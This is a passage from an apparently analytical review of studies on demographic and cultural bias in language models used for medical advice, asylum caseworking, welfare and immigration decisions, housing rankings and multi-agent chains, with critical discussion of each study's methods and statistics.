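The largest study of this kind, mentioned earlier, collected over 1.7 million recommendations for emergency patients and varied the patients' social circumstances more than their customs. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient descriptions. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic.

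The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income ones. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, including in cases with no clinical need for them. Extra care can also harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, just as a missing scan can delay a diagnosis.

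These effects are mainly demographic rather than cultural. Income and housing status don't describe a culture, so a model that offers fewer scans to poor patients isn't applying one culture's norms to another. Race can suggest a culture, but a race label alone doesn't show whether the model assumed something about the patient's way of life or simply treated the group differently.

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested ethnicity separately from wealth in three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They gave each model 19 clinical cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance. Each characteristic had two values, so every case had 32 versions. They ran each version 25 times on each model, for a total of 45,600 answers.

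Changing the patient's ethnicity significantly changed where the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases, but no ethnic group consistently fared worse. The models recommended sending minority patients to another facility 1.1 percentage points more often than Han patients. The gap between uninsured and insured patients was 4.5 points. Recommendations for scans did not differ significantly by any of the five characteristics.

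The ethnic differences were much larger when the models generated patients for medical teaching. Baichuan produced no minority patients for hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B. In Qwen's cases, 20–27% of the patients belonged to a minority, compared with 7.5–11.6% of real patients in national surveys. Students who learned from Qwen's cases might therefore overestimate how often minorities get these diseases.

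A study of gastroenterology also links differences in models' answers mostly to patients' social status. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, put 100 cases of digestive illness to ten models. The main differences were in referrals for mental health assessment. The odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no social description, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. The odds were also 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women. If a model would otherwise refer 20% of patients, odds 1.5 times as high would raise that to about 27%.

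### Separating bias from general instability

Models change some medical answers whenever the wording changes, which makes it easy to overestimate bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question without changing the gender, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was too small to show that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

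They also reanalysed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on two Llama models, comparing each edit with a rewording that changed about as much text. Only five of 120 tests remained statistically significant, all of them for dramatic language in the smaller model, and none of the gender effects remained. In another set of cases, about pain treatment, five demographic differences were significant, but harmless edits produced corresponding significant differences for four of them.

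This is a serious objection to studies that only count changed answers, but it does not prove that the models were unbiased. The reanalysed data covered just 100 cases, and the rewording itself may have changed the medical meaning of some of them. The objection is also weaker when a bias has a clear direction. "High-income" and "low-income" differ by one word, so instability alone is unlikely to explain why high-income patients got more scans across 1,000 cases. An unstable diagnosis is a problem for the patient whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to ignore religion would not help if any added sentence can change its answer.

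The published record probably exaggerates how common bias is. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. They warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Their count of ten out of 11 studies finding racial or ethnic bias is also too high, because their own table describes two of the 11 as finding no significant bias. One of the two found that GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between racial and ethnic groups.

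The next table separates the cultural results from the demographic ones.

| Result | What differed between patients | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy with two cues (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri) | Identity together with a cultural setting | Probably cultural, though the control changed less text |
| About one point lower accuracy (Testoni and Calixto) | Religion | No clear cultural effect, since "heterosexual" did the same |
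| Lower accuracy (Testoni and Calixto) | Sexual orientation | Demographic |
| More scans for the rich (Mount Sinai) | Income | Demographic |
| Slightly more referrals elsewhere (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) | Han or minority ethnicity | Demographic, with a possible cultural part |
| More mental health referrals (Levartovsky and colleagues) | Income, housing and gender identity | Demographic |

### Advice that should change

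Ramadan is the clearest case where medical advice has to adapt. Alomair and colleagues cite an estimate of 150 million Muslims with diabetes. The daily fast, without food or water, can last 10 to 20 hours, depending on the season and place. A patient who fasts while taking the usual doses of diabetes medication risks dangerously low or high blood sugar, dehydration and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. International guidelines therefore recommend assessing each patient's risk before Ramadan and give separate instructions for each drug.

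The training course *Clinical Considerations While Providing Care for Patients During Ramadan* teaches health professionals to take a specific history from patients who wish to fast. Before changing any doses, a doctor has to know whether the patient intends to fast. A chatbot that receives a single question often lacks this information, and a test that scores only its first reply could count asking the patient as a failure.

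Human care often falls short here too. In *Ramadan fasting practices and acute complications*, a survey of 242 young Arab patients with diabetes, 55.4% said a physician had discussed adjusting their insulin before Ramadan, and only 49.6% said they had received advice on what to do about low blood sugar while fasting. The survey relied on patients' memories, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Still, a chatbot that gave correct advice most of the time could help many patients, even if it fell well short of the guideline.

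Models can adapt well when someone tells them exactly who the audience is. The review by Omar and colleagues describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated common questions about kidney transplants into Spanish, with instructions to tailor the text to Hispanic patients. The translations scored higher than human translations on both accuracy and cultural sensitivity. But the models were given a correct English text and did not have to infer anything about the reader.

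### Inferring a patient's preferences from conversation

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task of using earlier conversations to work out what a patient wants. Its simulated patients, or personas, came from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and each accepted some of their culture's values and rejected others. The researchers built the test in four steps.

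1. They took health-related values and customs from profiles written by experts on each culture. One Afghan custom, for example, is to avoid questioning a health professional. It rests on two values, respect for authority and politeness.
2. They created ten personas per culture and randomly gave each persona a score of +1 or −1 for every value. A persona's score for a custom is the average over the values behind it: μ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n. A persona who holds both of the values above has μ = 1 and follows the custom. One who holds neither has μ = −1 and avoids it. One who holds only one has μ = 0, and the test leaves that custom out.
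3. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an AI assistant, most of them on everyday subjects. The personas never stated where they came from, but could use a greeting such as "Namaste" or mention eating halal food.
4. The researchers put 52 real questions from health forums to each model on behalf of each persona, or 60 × 52 = 3,120 in all. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how an answer should treat each custom that the persona followed or avoided, then scored the answers against it.

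The follow rate, F, is how often an answer accommodated a custom that the persona wanted to follow. The avoid rate, A, is how often it respected the persona's wish to avoid a custom. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2FA / (F + A), which is low if either rate is low. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3.5% | 47.3% |
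| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A full list of the persona's preferences | 22.2% | 50.9% |

With the earlier conversations, the overall score was 0.115, the harmonic mean of a 6.5% follow rate and a 51.7% avoid rate. Most of the avoid rate required no understanding of the patient. GPT-5.2 reached 47.3% when it knew nothing about the persona, because an answer that never mentions a custom often satisfies someone who wants to avoid it. The conversations added only 4.4 percentage points to the avoid rate and 3 to the follow rate.

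Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the gap to a Western default in the models. That is plausible, but the scoring would produce a similar gap for any model that gives short, general advice. The average Chinese persona followed 7.8 customs and avoided 7.9, so a single answer had to satisfy about 16 items. These could include a dislike of appointments on dates containing the number 4 and a reluctance to donate organs. A good doctor answering a question about a rash would ignore most of them. The researchers kept only health questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to more than 90% of the customs, but few ordinary questions seem likely to meet that standard.

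Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the checklists and marked its own answers. When two people checked 50 answers, they agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and the other 62%, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Comparisons between rows of the table are more reliable because the same model scored them all, and they show that GPT-5.2 made little use of the conversations. Even with an explicit list of preferences, it accommodated fewer than a quarter of the customs that patients wanted to follow.

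A higher follow rate would not always mean better medical care. Some customs on the list are useful to accommodate, such as adjusting medicines during Ramadan or involving the family in a decision. Others can harm the patient, such as waiting until an illness is severe to seek care, playing down pain, or stopping a prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade. A doctor should know about these habits in order to discourage them. When the researchers validated the scoring, they defined success as agreement with the persona's preference, so advice could score well on culture and still be unsafe. A better adaptation test would have clinicians mark which preferences should change the treatment, which should change only how the doctor explains it, and which the doctor should challenge.

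Medical advice can also be accurate but presented less clearly to some patients. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) had models answer the same medical questions for simulated patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. Indigenous and intersex patients received more complex, less readable advice. A patient's ethnicity is no reason to make instructions harder to understand, so tests should check that readability stays the same across ethnic groups, even where other parts of the answer should adapt.

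### Whether doctors act on the advice

Only a trial with clinicians can show whether a skewed recommendation changes a decision. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half were randomly assigned to see a white man and half to see a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

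Physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points in both groups. The advice therefore barely changed the difference in how physicians treated the two patients. They were 16 points more accurate for the Black woman before the advice and 15 points more accurate after it.

This null result shows that sound advice can help both patients equally, but the trial could not show what happens when the advice is skewed. For two of the four questions, every physician saw the same prepared answer from GPT-4, whichever patient they had watched. For the other two, they could question GPT-4 freely. The researchers had also checked that its suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or gender.

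The trial was also small, with 25 physicians per group. If we assume that individual physicians' gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.8 × √(2/25), or about 0.23 questions. The trial could then have missed a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between the two patients. All the results come from a single case of chest pain.

Other experiments have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice that is not culturally biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

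*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often physicians accept good and bad advice from a model. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They were therefore more likely to accept good advice than bad, but still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model contradicted it.

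Physicians were more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. With such a citation, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Because the physicians judged the citations themselves, the answers they considered well supported may also have been more convincing in other ways. The result is still worrying for cultural bias, because a biased answer can cite a genuine source. For example, a reputable guideline that assumes three meals a day would support the wrong tablet schedule for a patient who is fasting.

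These figures allow a rough estimate of how many cultural errors might reach a decision. GPT-5.2's harmful flip rate with both cues averaged about 5.5% over the three groups. In 1,000 cases that both the model and the doctor would get right without any cultural details, the model would therefore get about 55 wrong once both cues were added. If doctors gave up their own answer in 35.4% of those 55 cases, about 19 patients would get a wrong decision. The number would be about 36 if each wrong answer came with a supporting citation, and about 4 if none did.

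The estimate combines exam questions from one study with doctors from another, and it leaves out cases in which a cultural detail improved the model's answer. It also assumes that doctors resist cultural errors as well as other errors. They might do better if the error depends on an obvious stereotype, or worse if they share the assumption behind it. Researchers could measure this directly by randomly assigning doctors to see either a wrong answer from the exam benchmark or the answer the model gave to the same question without the cultural details.

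Patients who ask a chatbot at home have no doctor to catch an error. None of the chatbot tests described here tracked what people did with the advice, and correct advice in a patient's own language can still fail if the patient misunderstands or doesn't trust it. A trial could randomly assign people with diabetes to receive either general advice or advice that follows the Ramadan guidelines, in the language they speak at home, and ask them to write down when they would take each dose. A clinician could then correct any dangerous plan before the fast began.

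## Public administration: case files, rankings and official information

Public offices already use language models to summarise files. An official deciding a claim often has little besides the file, so a detail missing from the summary may never affect the decision, whereas a doctor who doubts a model's advice can examine the patient again. Researchers have tested how models judge or rank applicants, and how well chatbots answer citizens' questions about official matters.

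### The British asylum trials

In Britain, people who claim asylum explain in an interview why they fear returning home. The transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes trials of two tools for the caseworkers who decide these claims. One summarises the transcript, and the other searches the department's notes on the claimant's country and writes an answer to the caseworker's question.

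The department, Britain's interior ministry, tried the summary tool in two offices for two eight-week periods in 2024. Caseworkers recorded 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Caseworkers who had a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar share of each were sound. They attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool. This offers limited reassurance, because the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the trial could not show how caseworkers would respond to them.

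Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Some complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made it slow to check.

The evaluation was meant to compare the tool's effects across nationalities, but only the most common nationality had enough cases to test. For that nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between caseworkers with and without the tool. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since most people who saw biased scores in the German hiring experiment did not notice the bias.

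### Summaries of summaries

In the trial of the search tool, 50 caseworkers used it and 30 did not. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and 79% of the users who answered a survey were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. The Home Office found similar outcomes across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum but did not publish the underlying figures.

*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objects that the tool produces "summaries of summaries". The country notes already condense longer reports, and the department is slow to update them. Condensing them again could remove the detail that an unusual claim depends on, such as a note's only sentence about a small religious minority. If such omissions mainly affected the same minorities, they would be a form of cultural bias.

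The objection describes a real risk, but not how often it occurs. A hurried caseworker skimming a long note can miss the same sentence, so the tool's omissions should be compared with the caseworker's. The department responds that caseworkers must still open the full note before they decide. This protects the claimant only if caseworkers read the note carefully, rather than looking just for the passage that the tool has already described.

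Open Rights Group also argues that a model trained mostly on English and Western text may misinterpret interviews with people whose first language is not English. The evidence on training text makes this plausible, but nobody has published the error rates by nationality or language needed to test it.

### The tools in use

The government argues that its search and summary tools for asylum caseworkers save time in an overloaded system and leave the decision to a person. In *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model behind both as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now old.

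Summaries have done worse in use than in the trial. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the department's specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first review. The specialists then rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 failed. If the second review is more reliable, the failure rate is 30 / 203, or about 15%.

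That rate is not directly comparable with the trial's 9%, because the standards differ. In the trial, specialists could remove a summary for missing information. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that, under the newer marking form, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary does not fail for a low score on that alone. The share of summaries with a serious omission could therefore be higher than 15%.

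Open Rights Group criticises the department for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries, but the number checked matters more than the percentage. A random sample of 203 gives the overall failure rate to within about five percentage points, however many summaries the tool has written. But a sample of that size is far too small to compare nationalities. If 20 of the summaries concerned Eritreans and three of those failed, the true failure rate for Eritreans could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. To look for cultural bias, the department would need to check several hundred summaries for each large nationality and record the language of each interview.

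The search tool has no comparable checks. According to Electronic Immigration Network, a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool. The department wrote in 2025 that it had assessed how both tools affect equality, but it has not published the assessments.

The tools' effect on speed is also uncertain. According to the campaigners' analysis of official data, the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has risen by 29%. Staffing and policy could also have changed, so these figures do not prove that the tools caused the delays, but they do show that saving minutes on one task need not lead to faster decisions.

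Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools. The tools were still in use in late October 2026, and the independent inspector of borders and immigration was considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector had asked the campaigners for more information but would not confirm its plans. The Home Office said it monitors the tools regularly and would publish new evaluations.

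### How far caseworkers rely on the summaries

Ministers maintain that the summary saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth points out that the trial measured the 23 minutes on the task of reviewing the transcript, and concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because a reader who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping any of it. The department could settle the question by recording which transcript pages caseworkers open and for how long.

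Existing checks are unlikely to catch many errors in the summaries. Caseworkers do not have to check a summary against the transcript, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). The department's monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers read the evidence, but does not cover the summary itself. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and Illingworth found that the inbox had received seven reports in four months. Claimants are the most likely to notice a missing fact and may correct the record of their interview, but the department does not tell them that it used AI or show them the summary.

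The trial observed real official decisions and found no sign that the summaries changed their quality. Any effect of cultural bias on asylum decisions is still only inferred. Researchers could measure it by taking old cases with final outcomes and randomly giving caseworkers either a complete summary or one that omits a fact specific to the claimant's culture. For example, if a claimant dated an arrest by a religious festival, a summary that reported only "could not give a date" would make the account look vague. The experiment would show whether caseworkers then doubted the account more.

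### Testing summaries of real files

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics showed how to test a summary tool on real records. He made a copy of each of 617 English social-care records with the person's gender swapped, then had several models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, which could make women's needs look less serious. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

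The study concerned gender and measured only the summaries, so any effect on the care people received is again an inference. Its method is still useful for studying cultural bias, because real files are long and untidy, and a model has to select which details to keep. But culture is harder to swap than gender. If testers changed an Eritrean who fled military service into an Albanian, the whole claim would change. They would have to alter smaller details, such as a name or the calendar a person uses, and have a caseworker confirm that the claim stayed the same.

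A larger test with shorter texts found almost no bias. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise requests in Dutch and English while varying the person's age, gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Mexican, African-American or European-American). They then removed the words that revealed these characteristics and asked the model to approve or reject the request from the summary alone. If the model had selected worse facts for Turkish applicants, it would have approved fewer of them. Background made no significant difference in either language.

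This null result is probably weak evidence about asylum files. The original requests averaged 120 words, so a summary had few facts to omit, and each contained balanced arguments for and against. With a 50-page interview, a model has far more opportunity to omit the detail on which a claim depends. Text length may also explain why Rickman found differences and Huijzer and Chen did not, although the two studies also tested different models.

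Summaries may be least useful where officials most need help. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, using a version of Llama that ran on local computers to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The model could help caseworkers spot gaps in their work, but it missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise. The study did not compare cultures, but one sample goal was for a child to grow up with parents who show "healthy conflict resolution", and ideas of what is healthy vary between cultures. Tests of such a tool should include families who handle disputes in ways that are harmless to the child but uncommon in the model's training data.

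### Yes-or-no decisions in Dutch and English

Huijzer and Chen also asked the models to decide requests directly. They started with 70 invented requests, such as for a work visa, a welfare payment or a mortgage. The prompts either stated the person's background or suggested it with a name. All combinations of age, gender, background, language and instructions produced 151,200 prompts. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to "Yes".

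The largest gap by background came from GPT-4o in Dutch, when the prompt stated the person's background. The probability of approval was 19.48 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans. But this figure covers only ten of the 70 requests, because the researchers left out those where the model's answer was nearly certain. Across all 70, the gap was 3.70 points. The ten uncertain requests account for most of it:

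19.48 × 10 / 70 = 2.78 points

The other 60 contribute the remaining 0.92. An agency that wants to know how many applicants the bias might affect should look at the smaller of the two figures, while an applicant with a borderline case has more reason to worry about the larger one.

The Dutch prompts are more relevant to UWV for comparing people who live in the Netherlands. On the same ten requests, applicants with Dutch and Turkish backgrounds scored 5.6 and 5.5 points below the average for all backgrounds, respectively, while Moroccan applicants scored 4.1 points above it. GPT-4o therefore did not simply favour the majority or disfavour minorities. GPT-3.5 scored Turkish applicants significantly lower than European-Americans in both languages when the prompt stated their background.

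Names had a weaker effect than stated backgrounds. With GPT-4o in Dutch, the gap between the highest and lowest groups across all 70 requests was 3.70 points when the prompt stated a background and 2.45 when it gave only a name. The gaps were also larger in Dutch than in English, so an agency can't rely on a test in English alone.

These results are evidence of unequal treatment by background, not of a preference for one culture's norms. Huijzer and Chen suggest that developers overcorrected for discrimination in post-training, but they did not test this. The decisions were simulated, and a shift in probability does not always change a decision. If a system picks the more likely answer, raising the probability of "Yes" from 45% to 55% changes the decision, but raising it from 60% to 79% does not.

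### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, repeated a well-known survey experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. In each of 10,000 trials, the model played an American immigration officer and chose between two applicants. The profiles varied at random in nine characteristics, including country of origin, education, job, English ability and reason for applying, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of each one separately.

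The researchers used a standard model of choice in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from an applicant's score. If two applicants differ only in their country, the probability of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂))

where β₁ and β₂ are the estimated scores for the two countries. The table uses this formula and the published scores to show how often each decision-maker would choose an applicant over an otherwise identical one from India. A figure of 50% means no preference.

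| Country of origin | Human participants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| France | 52% | 57% | 48% |
| Philippines | 52% | 49% | 54% |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| China | 47% | 50% | 49% |
| Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

Mao and Zhao conclude that the models favour applicants from richer countries. GPT-3.5's choices partly support this, since it preferred Germans, Poles and French people to Indians. GPT-4's choices do not support it, because it favoured Iraqis and Sudanese people about as much as Germans, and would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Mexican 65% of the time. The researchers also write that most countries had no significant effect, but five of the nine did for GPT-4.

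Their conclusion rests largely on interviews in which they asked the models to rate countries and explain their decisions. The models praised Germany and France, rated Poland lower, and suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. Yet GPT-4 chose Polish applicants at least as readily as German ones, despite its ratings. The interviews still matter if an office plans to have the model write assessments, because a caseworker might read the suggestion about security checks.

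Applicants' English had a much larger effect than their nationality. GPT-4 would choose an applicant who spoke through an interpreter over an otherwise identical fluent speaker only 12% of the time, compared with 30% for the human participants. Much of this difference arises because the models applied nearly all their preferences more consistently than people did. Relative to the weight they gave a graduate degree, GPT-4 and people penalised the use of an interpreter about equally, but GPT-4 penalised broken English roughly twice as heavily as people did.

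An office that checked only the effect of the country label could miss unequal outcomes that arise through language. Whether the effect of language counts as bias depends on the task. Fluent English may be a lawful criterion for a skilled worker's visa, but a lack of it is no reason to doubt that someone fled persecution. The experiment estimated one average effect of language across job-seekers, refugees and people joining their families. All its decisions were simulated, and no immigration officer saw the models' choices.

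### Ranking people for housing

Some offices have to rank people because they can't help everyone. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real assessments of homeless people in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the records private, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each model compared pairs of households and chose the one more in need of intensive help. The researchers combined the choices into a full ranking, then repeated the process.

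The two rankings from the same model often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of households and d is the difference between a household's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The values ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. Rearranging the formula gives the typical change in position:

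√(Σd² / n) = √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6)

Running the program again typically moved a household by about 226 places in the worst case, DeepSeek's rankings of the 561 young people, and by about 96 places in the best case, its rankings of the 325 single adults. A household near the cut-off for housing could therefore gain or lose its place from one run to the next.

The models' rankings also correlated only weakly with the two scoring systems used in St. Louis (between −0.20 and 0.22). To compare both with caseworkers' decisions, the researchers calculated how often each ranked a household that received intensive housing help above one that did not. A random ranking would do this 50% of the time. For single adults, the main scoring system did so 69% of the time, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance.

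A model's failure to predict a caseworker's decision is not always a flaw. Whether a household gets housing also depends on what is vacant that week, and critics have said the scoring system itself is biased against some groups. The instability of the models' rankings is harder to defend, because no principle of fairness requires a different order each time. But it may be worse in these small models than in larger ones. In a separate task with ten pairs of households, eight models, including GPT-4, usually gave the same answer when researchers repeated a question.

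In that second task, when the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to give the longer-term housing to the lower-risk household. GPT-3.5 did the opposite. American homelessness services generally give priority to the most vulnerable, so most of the models applied a different principle from the one communities had adopted through a political process.

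The study reports no comparison by race, ethnicity or nationality. A test for such differences would face the same instability as the medical tests. If a household can move 200 places in the ranking when nothing has changed, a move of 50 places after a change of name doesn't show that the name caused it.

Caseworkers in St. Louis made the real allocations without seeing the models' rankings, so the models' influence is simulated. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose which of two homeless households to help, and some participants saw a computer's risk predictions. The predictions moved undecided participants towards helping lower-risk households and strengthened the preferences of the others. Trained officials may respond differently. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare workers noticed errors in risk scores and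 overrode them, or changed the information they entered to get a different score. Caseworkers can more easily challenge a score that contradicts what they know about a family than a summary that omits a fact they have never seen.

### Answers to voters

Citizens also ask chatbots about official matters such as how to register to vote. In 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration that included the news outlet Proof News, asked several leading models the same questions about the American election in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers contained inaccuracies, compared with 43% of the English ones. All of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, so the figures do not describe today's chatbots, but asking the same questions in two languages is still a good way to test them.

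A state's voter registration deadline is the same in every language, so an invariance test suits this part of an answer. Other parts should adapt to the user's language. A Spanish speaker may need to know whether the county provides Spanish ballots or an interpreter, which a word-for-word translation of the English answer would leave out.

The gap could arise because the model understands Spanish questions less well, or because search finds fewer official pages in Spanish, as it found fewer useful pages for Hindi news. An electoral office could test which by giving the model the correct official page and asking again in both languages. If the gap disappeared, search would be the likely cause, and the office could reduce the gap by publishing more pages in Spanish.

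Any effect on official decisions is only an inference here, and it would be indirect. A voter who trusts a chatbot's wrong deadline applies too late, and the official who rejects the application follows the law. The office's records would show a late application but not the chatbot's role in it. To find such cases, the office would have to ask people who missed the deadline where they got the date and in which language.

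## Whether bias grows as it passes from step to step

Most of the tests described so far measured a single step, but many systems have several. The Home Office's search tool, for example, condenses notes that already condense longer reports. A small skew in the first summary could grow, shrink or stay the same by the time a caseworker reads the last one. Researchers have studied this mostly with groups of agents that pass opinions to each other, and some results show bias growing while others show it shrinking.

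### What a later step can do to an earlier bias

In the earlier example of the asylum claimant, the summary left out the religious festival by which he dated his arrest. Suppose a second model then ranks claims by how credible they look. It receives only the summary, so it cannot recover the missing detail. The bias stays the same if the second model gives the missing date no weight, but it grows if the model ranks the claim lower because the account seems vague, since the omission then leads to a worse outcome for the claimant.

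A later step can also repair the damage, but usually only if it receives the original material. It can instead hide the bias, for example by polishing the summary into fluent official prose, which makes the omission harder to notice. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) found something similar when models adapted 60 English maths problems for seven languages. The models changed surface details but kept assumptions from the original culture, and problems that looked local sometimes contained another region's customs.

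Models also tend to treat what they receive as fact. In the experiment with misleading medical hints, GPT-5.4 adopted wrong answers far more often when the prompt attributed them to an authority than to a patient. Models may trust a summary from an earlier step in a similar way. Each step also adds its own tendencies. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models revised their own translations and other texts for ten rounds, and their bias in favour of their own output increased.

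### Measuring growth in a chain of agents

If Bᵢ is the average bias after step i, two ratios describe how it changes:

αᵢ = Bᵢ / Bᵢ₋₁

βᵢ = Bᵢ / B₀

α is the bias at one step divided by the bias at the step before it, and β is the bias at that step divided by the bias at the start. A value above 1 means amplification. If the bias goes from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.12, α is 1.5 at the first handover and 0.8 at the second, while β ends at 1.2. The last step reduced the bias, but it remained above its starting level.

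Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, used these ratios to test eight models. They took 70 scenarios, such as a kidney transplant or a work visa, from a discrimination test by Anthropic and gave each scenario three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. An agent divided a probability of 1 among the candidates and gave a reason. In the simplest test, four copies of the same model did this in turn, and each read the reasons of all the agents before it.

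The bias score was the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly an agent spreads the probability:

G = Σ(2l − k − 1)p₍ₗ₎ / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of candidates and p₍ₗ₎ is the l-th smallest probability. Suppose one agent gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the next gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the probabilities in ascending order, the scores are:

G = (−2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

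G = (−2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.6

The paper gives 0.267 and 0.400 for the same example because its calculation divides by k, which is 3, instead of k − 1. The ratio is 1.5 either way, so the difference does not affect α or β. It does affect how to read the published scores, which are also divided by 3 and therefore can't exceed two-thirds.

With three candidates, the score depends only on the gap in probability between the most and least favoured candidates, which is 1.5 times the published score. The table shows the published scores for the simplest chain.

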